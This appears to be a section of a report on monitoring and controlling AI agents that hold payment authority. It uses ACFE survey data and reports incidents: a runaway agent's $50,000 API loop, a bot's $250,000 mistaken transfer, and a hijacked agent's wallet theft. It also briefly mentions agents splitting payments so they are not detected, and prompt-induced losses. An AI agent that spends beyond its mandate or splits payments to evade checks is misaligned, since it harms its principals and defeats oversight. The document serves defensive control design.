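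The Andersen study's method applies to AI agents better than its estimate does. An operator can reproduce the extra scrutiny that followed Andersen's collapse by choosing some agents at random and having people thoroughly examine all their payments. Suppose routine monitoring finds 40 improper payments among 100,000, and the thorough review finds 120 among another 100,000. Routine monitoring then catches at most about a third of improper payments, with a margin of error running from roughly 23% to 48%. With a tenth as many payments, the result would be almost useless because it couldn't rule out that routine monitoring catches everything. Random selection removes the need for the Andersen study's least defensible assumption, and the operator doesn't have to plant fake improper payments.

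### Which tools fraud examiners use

In October 2025, ACFE sent a separate technology survey to 77,392 members and received 713 usable replies, a response rate of 0.9%. People who like technology are probably more willing to answer 30 questions about it, so the results may well overstate how widely organisations use these tools.

According to ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, 82% of respondents' organisations use some kind of data analysis against fraud. About half look for anomalies, and about half apply fixed business rules. A quarter use AI or machine learning, up from 18% in 2024, and another 28% expect to adopt it within two years.

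Outgoing payments are the most common target, but only 43% of the organisations analyse them for fraud. More than half would have no such analysis in place if they gave an agent payment authority now. PYMNTS's *AI Fights Back*, from October 2026, reports that 57% of companies use no AI tools to detect fraud in supplier payments. The other 43% presumably do, well above ACFE's 25% for fraud analysis in general. The year between the surveys may explain some of the difference, and "AI tools" can also include features that came with a company's payment software.

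Existing analysis is also poorly suited to the records that agents produce, because an agent's instructions, source documents and stated reasons are mostly text. While 79% of the organisations analyse internal structured data such as ledgers, only 34% analyse internal text, images or other unstructured material. The other 66% might detect three payments of £800 to one supplier, but they would not analyse the sentence in which the agent planned to split the order.

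Of the respondents, 64% found data analysis very beneficial for reviewing more transactions, but only 46% found it very beneficial for accuracy, which ACFE defines as reducing false positives. The responses on accuracy are consistent with banks' long history of false alarms. Both figures reflect impressions, and most respondents may never have measured either benefit. Only 6% were completely confident that they could explain how AI models reach decisions about fraud. This is a problem for forensic accountants, who may have to defend their findings in court. A match between an invoice and a list of paid invoices is much easier to defend than an AI model's decision.

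### Money that deployed agents have lost

An agent that wastes money by mistake would not appear in ACFE's collection, because no person enriched themselves, so reports of such cases come from operators and the press. The few cases described below vary in how well they are documented, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents lose money.

In the most instructive case, an agent ran up a bill of about $50,000 without being instructed to pay anyone. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes how an unnamed financial-services provider used the agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and let it read and change the billing databases. The agent encountered a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to fix the record, and each attempt made more calls to paid software services. It made over 15,000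 calls in under an hour and disrupted live transactions before anyone noticed. The details are second-hand, because Churchill writes for an AI company's blog and is retelling a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security subsidiary Mandiant.

The typical fraudster in ACFE's collection took about $9,400 a month and would have needed more than five months to steal that much. Most of the accounting controls would have been too slow. There was no purchase order to match, and the invoice would have arrived long after the calls. The agent still had payment authority, because it could commit its principal's money without approval. A company that looks only at agents with bank account access will overlook agents like this one.

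Churchill argues that the missing control was a spending ceiling that stops the agent, rather than a dashboard that reports the bill afterwards. The calls cost about $3.30 each, so a cap of $500 an hour would have stopped the agent after roughly 150 calls, or about 36 seconds at the average rate. A count of calls per ledger entry, like the ratios that AT&T's auditors used, would also have exposed the loop almost at once, but it would have limited the loss only if the alarm could suspend the agent.

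Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports a larger loss from a simpler error. A trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. Recognising this payment as unusual doesn't require a statistical model. A limit on each transfer, enforced by a conventional program that the bot couldn't change, would have blocked it. A test run after payment would also have detected it, but too late to prevent the loss. Finder notes that users are responsible for such mistakes.

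In March 2025 an attacker stole 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000, from the wallet of aixbt, an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrencies. Its developer said that the attacker had broken into the dashboard that controls the agent and queued two replies that made it send the money. If so, the attacker didn't have to deceive the model, and better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have prevented the theft. A list of approved payees would have, if changing it required a second person and a login separate from the dashboard.

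Some published totals are too vague to use. The Journal of Accountancy cites a 2025 report by the security company Adversa that said simple prompts had caused losses of over $100,000. The figure alone doesn't show whose money was lost, whether the systems had payment authority or which control failed. It may also include incidents that others have reported separately. Anthropic's account of Project Vend, its own shop, is far more detailed, but the project was an experiment whose customers were invited to test the agent's limits.

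A spending cap or a payee list would have prevented or greatly reduced each of the three losses. Both controls are cheap, and neither depends on understanding the agent. But these cases became public partly because the sums were large and the failures obvious. Consumers have little reason to report smaller losses if they don't expect a refund, and *Can You Get Your Money Back If an AI Agent Makes a Financial Mistake?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes their legal protection as murky. A seller that overcharges slightly on thousands of tiny purchases could get past both controls and would probably never make the news.
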